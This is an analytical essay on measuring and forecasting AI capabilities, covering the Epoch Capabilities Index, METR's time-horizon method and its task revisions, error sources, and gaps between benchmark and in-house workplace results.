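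Lee's analysis also illustrates that a single overall score doesn't show how a model's performance varies by subject. At the time, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, while Astra's score for mathematics was 170. A mathematics score of 170 means that the model does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model with an overall score of 170.

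### Are the steps equal?

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics of such scales object that benchmark scores can rank models without showing that equal steps on the scale are equal improvements. If only the order is meaningful, we can stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, which changes the shape of the trend.

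The table relabels each capability C as S = e^C. The benchmark in the last column has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1.

| Year | Capability C | Capability S | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 20.1 | 73% |

The same models, in the same order and with the same scores, show steady progress in C and exponential progress in S. S also has a sensible meaning, since doubling it doubles a model's odds of success (right answers for each wrong one). The scores are therefore no evidence that C is the true measure of capability and S a distortion of it.

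This happens with published measures too. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale is roughly linear in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a steady gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a time horizon that grows about 7.6-fold each year. Progress across much the same models therefore looks linear when plotted on their scale but exponential when plotted as a time horizon.

The equal steps in the index come from assuming that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve, with only difficulty and slope varying between benchmarks. It's hard to see why chess puzzles, science questions and software repairs should all share that shape. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, any change to the models' index values that kept the models in the same order would fit the scores equally well.

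Researchers also tend to write benchmarks that separate the models of the day, so the benchmarks change as the models do. Suppose that models gain one unit of knowledge and two units of reasoning every year. An index that gives knowledge three quarters of the weight and reasoning one quarter rises by 1.25 units a year. If new benchmarks then reverse those weights, the index rises by 1.75 units a year. Progress seems to speed up by 40%, although neither ability has accelerated. Such a shift could have contributed to the break in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and many new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning.

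However, a smooth change of scale can't produce a sudden doubling of speed, though it can turn a straight line into a steadily steepening curve. It multiplies the speeds just before and just after a given date by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. For a change of scale to produce a sudden doubling, the scale would have to bend sharply at the capability models had reached by that date, as it might where one generation of benchmarks replaces another.

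When Epoch AI compared several curves by how well they predicted unseen data, two separate straight lines did best on three of its four metrics. This is evidence that the break in those metrics is real, and evidence against attributing the acceleration to a smooth relabelling of the scale. A change in the benchmarks could still explain the break, since it could have affected all three metrics. Refitting the index with only the benchmarks that existed before each model would be a useful check, though it would leave fewer scores.

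### What successful prediction can justify

The best reply to the objection is that a scale can be useful without equal steps. If it predicts scores that weren't used to fit it, it reflects something about the models beyond their results on the original benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.81 between predicted and actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. This is weaker evidence for a single scale than it looks, because the predictions were fitted partly to those results. Their comparison with time horizons is a better test. They fitted a line relating their combined scale to time horizons for about 60% of the models METR had measured, then predicted the time horizons of the rest with an R² of 0.85. The median R² for predictions from single benchmarks was 0.62, although FrontierMath alone reached 0.97 with only about ten models.

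BenchPress's predictions of missing scores also support the reply. But BenchPress worked best with two factors, so a single scale leaves out some predictable differences between models. For example, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

If the index predicts well, forecasters can reasonably use it to estimate how a model will score on a similar benchmark, or roughly when the best models will reach a given score. Either C or S would work for this, as long as the trend and the benchmark's curve are on the same scale.

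Several other claims hold under any relabelling because they depend only on order. These include claims about which model is ahead, when models first reached a given level, how many months one company trails another, and how much compute is needed to reach the same level. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed falls about sixfold each year, although their calculation assumes that capability rises in a straight line with log compute. Their estimates for individual model families range from no improvement to a factor of 50.

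C and S predict the same scores but give different sizes for every gain, so accurate prediction doesn't establish that two 10-point gains are equally large improvements in capability. It also doesn't establish that AI capability in general is accelerating, or that models are halfway to some distant goal. We could require all benchmarks to share one logistic curve and use the scale that best fits the data. Equal steps on that scale would represent, at most, equal steps in the log odds of success on benchmarks, and the relation between those odds and anything else we care about could still be curved.

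Models with high scores may also fall short at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. To forecast when a model will meet that standard, someone would have to score successive models on such tasks and check whether the index predicts the results.

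## Does measuring tasks in human time give a trend that can be extrapolated?

METR measures an AI model by how long the tasks it can do would take a skilled person. Unlike an index point, an hour means something outside the benchmark. Many forecasts start from METR's graph, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The growth rate in the graph has held up fairly well under reanalysis. But the hours could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and models do much worse on some real work than one would expect from the hours.

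### From a stopwatch to a doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Its tasks come from software engineering and AI research, and range from things a person does in seconds to projects that take more than eight hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the current procedure. Software engineers typically make about four attempts at each task in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For example, successes after 30 minutes and 2 hours give a human time of 1 hour. METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used a time supplied by an expert instead.

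Each model then attempts each task several times, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. β measures how fast success falls with each doubling of task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the right-hand side is zero, t = 2^(α/β).

This is an item response model in which log human time replaces the estimated difficulty, so a task that no model has solved can still be placed on the scale if a person has done it.

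The made-up model below has a horizon of 1 hour and a β of 0.6.

| Human time of the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes people, and models usually finish much faster. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour mostly succeeds reliably on some one-hour tasks and fails reliably on others, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts by one model at one task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent given the task's length.

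METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, because similar tasks carry overlapping information. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. If the line rises by two doublings a year, the doubling time is six months. The method estimates the horizons without using release dates, so it does not force them to grow exponentially.

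### The same models on a revised task set

The original set had 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which left 228. Most of the removed and revised tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or let models pass by cheating. METR also remeasured 14 models, and comparing their old and new results shows how much the trend depends on the tasks.

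| Models in the trend | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row barely changes, partly because METR had to reuse the old estimates for the three oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the other rows, the revised tasks shorten the doubling time by about a fifth. The horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while that of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes, so the ratio between them grew from 54 to 91. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and considers the revised set an improvement.

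The starting year affects the trend more than the choice of tasks does. On the 228 tasks, a trend fitted from 2019 implies that horizons grow 3.6-fold a year, while one fitted from 2024 implies 17-fold. A forecaster who picks 2024 because growth looks faster from there is using the data to choose the model, and has only about two years of releases to fit.

METR also switched to different software for running the models. On the original tasks, the switch raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered GPT-4o's from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. Although these two changes are large, METR attributes only a small share of the overall revision to the software.

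### Claude Opus 4.6 runs out of tasks

The revised set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. The extra tasks still lowered the upper end of Opus 4.5's 95% confidence interval from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

The gain was lost with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.6 doublings, or nearly 11 months of progress at the rate measured since 2024. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software engineering tasks in the set that would take a person longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

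With so few failures on the longest tasks, the estimate of where a model's success rate falls to 50% depends on the slope β. Suppose a model solves 73% of eight-hour tasks and the benchmark has no longer ones. The fitted curve reaches 50% at 25 hours if β is 0.6, but at 45 hours if β is 0.4. Both slopes may fit the data from short tasks about equally well.

Minor decisions in the analysis start to matter for the same reason. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fit. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, so it slightly lowered the fitted growth rate. In its September pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five separate tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

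### Forecasts for the end of 2026

In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra used the trend to forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. Extending the growth of 2019 to 2025 would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. Because recent growth looked faster, she raised her median to 24 hours and put an 80% chance on the figure being below about 40. In March, after Opus 4.6, she guessed that it would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

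*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on 20 November. It added more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

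If a work week is 40 hours, the long-run trend was too low by a factor of a little over two, or about one doubling. Cotra's January median was closer, and her March guess was too high by at least a factor of 2.5, though a few weeks of the year remained. Missing by one doubling is respectable for a forecast made ten months ahead about something that grows this quickly. The comparison is loose, though, because the forecasts were about the old kind of task and the outcome was measured on a changed set.

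The 3.6-month doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the 89 and 131 days in the table. The differences are evidence of a slowdown or speed-up only if the estimates use the same tasks and starting year.

Cotra also doubts that time horizons still work as a measure for very long tasks. A one-hour bug fix is hard to divide among several people, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. A project of several months usually divides into pieces, and may be little more than a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of almost any size, and its measured horizon would rise sharply with little change in ability. She expects dividing projects this way to work only partly, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

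Reliability is also a limit, since the agent has to get every piece right. If it succeeds at each piece half the time, and someone can spot failures and have it retry them, it needs an average of two attempts per piece, but only if the attempts are independent. Nguyen and Fithian's nearly unanimous results suggest that an agent that fails a piece once will often fail it again.

One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring very long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. This would stop a bundle of small, separable tasks from counting as a single long task.

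### From 3 minutes to 30, and from 30 minutes to 5 hours

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using 26 models' results on the 228 tasks. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with f(log₂ t), where f is a curve, shared by all the models, that can rise at different rates but never fall. In a second version, they also let each task's difficulty deviate from the curve, with tasks in the same family sharing part of that deviation.

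The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The objection that equal steps on a scale need not be equal improvements therefore also applies to human time.

Suppose difficulty rises by 0.5 with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 32 minutes, where four doublings together add only 0.5. If ability rises by exactly one unit a year, the horizons in successive years will be 30 seconds, 2 minutes, 64 minutes, 4.3 hours and 17 hours. The horizon grows fourfold every year except one, when it grows 32-fold even though ability rises no faster that year.

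To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out about a fifth of the task families and predicted the results for those families. Both versions did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's published 95% intervals.

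METR's own graph has no such jump because its formula is linear in log time and doesn't follow the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their estimates of each model's ability without converting them to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates nearly matched METR's published horizons. So METR's graph may accurately show ability rising steadily, but with unreliable time labels between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

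An earlier forum critique, *How to game the METR plot*, gives an example of how a few tasks can shift the fitted curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes, yet it succeeded on almost 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours. It failed every task between two and four hours, and those failures lowered the fitted curve below its actual success rate on the shorter tasks.

The leading models have now passed the flat stretch, so it matters less for forecasting than for understanding past trends. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that the curve is not guaranteed to be straight beyond 30 hours, where the original tasks end. If week-long and month-long tasks turn out to be about equally hard for AI, horizons will jump across that range. If the curve steepens there, horizons will seem to stall.

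### Errors in the human times

METR's fit treats each human time as exact, though that time may come from two or three successful attempts or from an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through to the horizons and the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons changed much more.

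Including the uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase is expected, because averaging only the successes leaves out people who gave up but would have needed longer, so the recorded times are too short. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

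A constant error in the human times doesn't change the slope of the trend, just as a constant error in compute estimates wouldn't. If every human time is too short by a factor of 2.3, the whole line moves down by 1.2 doublings.

The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler points out that this could happen if METR had stronger engineers attempt the harder tasks, which can't be checked with the public data. Suppose the people who did the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-minute tasks. The recorded range from 1 minute to 16 hours is about 10 doublings, but a typical engineer would have taken 32 hours on the longest tasks, which makes it 11. The true doubling time would then be about 9% shorter than the measured one. The expert estimates that METR uses for most of its long tasks could introduce a similar error in either direction.

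In a long-range forecast, an error in the doubling time can matter more than an error in the starting level. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one, roughly a year of full-time work, takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months at 3.6 months each. If the starting level is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the forecast changes by about 4 months. Using the doubling time for 2019 onwards, 196 days, changes it to 36 months. The disputed starting level is the main concern when estimating what a model can do today.

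### Tasks that software can't grade

The evidence so far comes from tasks with an automatic scorer, most of them in software. Nguyen and Fithian recount that when METR tried the method on video understanding, it found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success and questioned whether the horizon was a sound measure there. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

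A weak correlation means a small β, which makes the horizon very sensitive to small changes in success rate. With a β of 0.6, a model that improves from 50% to 60% at a given task length lengthens its horizon by a factor of 1.6. With a β of 0.1, the same improvement multiplies the horizon by about 17. A graph of horizons in such a field could therefore show rapid growth or large swings when success rates had moved by only a few percentage points.

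The November update took a different approach to work that is hard to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

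Models have made progress on such work, however. METR described models' evaluation designs as "clearly below the bar" a year ago, and describes those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". This seems hard to reconcile with the finding that none was useful, unless a design can be above the bar without being useful. Two verbal grades a year apart also aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

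There is reason to expect the two kinds of work to diverge, because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones and is therefore easiest to apply to tasks that software can check. METR's original tasks all have automatic scorers. Automatic scoring lets METR measure progress on a task, but it also makes the task easier to train for, so a trend on such tasks may overstate progress on others.

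### Work inside OpenAI and Google

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the company's November report, its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The two statements are compatible, since a system can do some tasks that take days and still fail about half of those that take a few hours, especially if the longer tasks are better defined.

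A 46% success rate on tasks lasting two to four hours puts the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work at a little under three hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, roughly 15 times as long, though the two figures may not describe the same model. Newsroom America also notes that OpenAI reported worse results on tasks its employees had assigned than on METR's original ones.

The average hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. With a β of 0.6, that difference is equivalent to making a task about 16 times longer. A manager would therefore learn little about any particular job from a single internal horizon.

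The writer Ramez Naam argues for a larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares 80% horizons and finds that METR-style estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's when both sides refer to the same model. He estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model from any company on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

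The ratios of 33 and 41 are the relevant ones for the difference between benchmark and workplace, because the larger pair partly compares one company's model with another's. Naam calculated these ratios using long horizons that METR did not measure. He estimated those horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours. Under the relation that Ho and colleagues found, about 5 index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, and GPT-6 Astra's score has moved by 3 points between versions of the index. That alone would change the ratio by a factor of about 1.5, which is far too little to eliminate the difference between benchmark and workplace.

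Critics have raised other objections with Naam, including that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The second objection matters more for an 80% horizon than it would for a 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a β of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 8 hours. If 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible, perhaps because the request leaves out something essential, the model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon then drops to 1.6 hours, while its 50% horizon drops only to 26 hours. If more than 20% are impossible, the model has no 80% horizon, because it can't reach 80% at any task length.

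Impossible tasks could therefore account for a good part of a 33-fold gap even if the model is no worse at tasks that can be done. An employer might reasonably reply that unclear requests are part of the job and a good employee would notice what was missing and ask.

For extrapolation, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is constant. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the gap stays 33-fold, workplace horizons would reach today's benchmark figures in 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If that continued, METR's growth rate could be badly wrong for research at OpenAI even if it were exactly right for METR's own tasks.

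Four months is a short time to establish a growth rate, and OpenAI said in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks. If researchers hand over harder three-hour jobs as the agents improve, the success rate on three-hour jobs will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. OpenAI could separate changes in ability from changes in difficulty by running each new model on a fixed sample of its June tasks, including those the agents failed.
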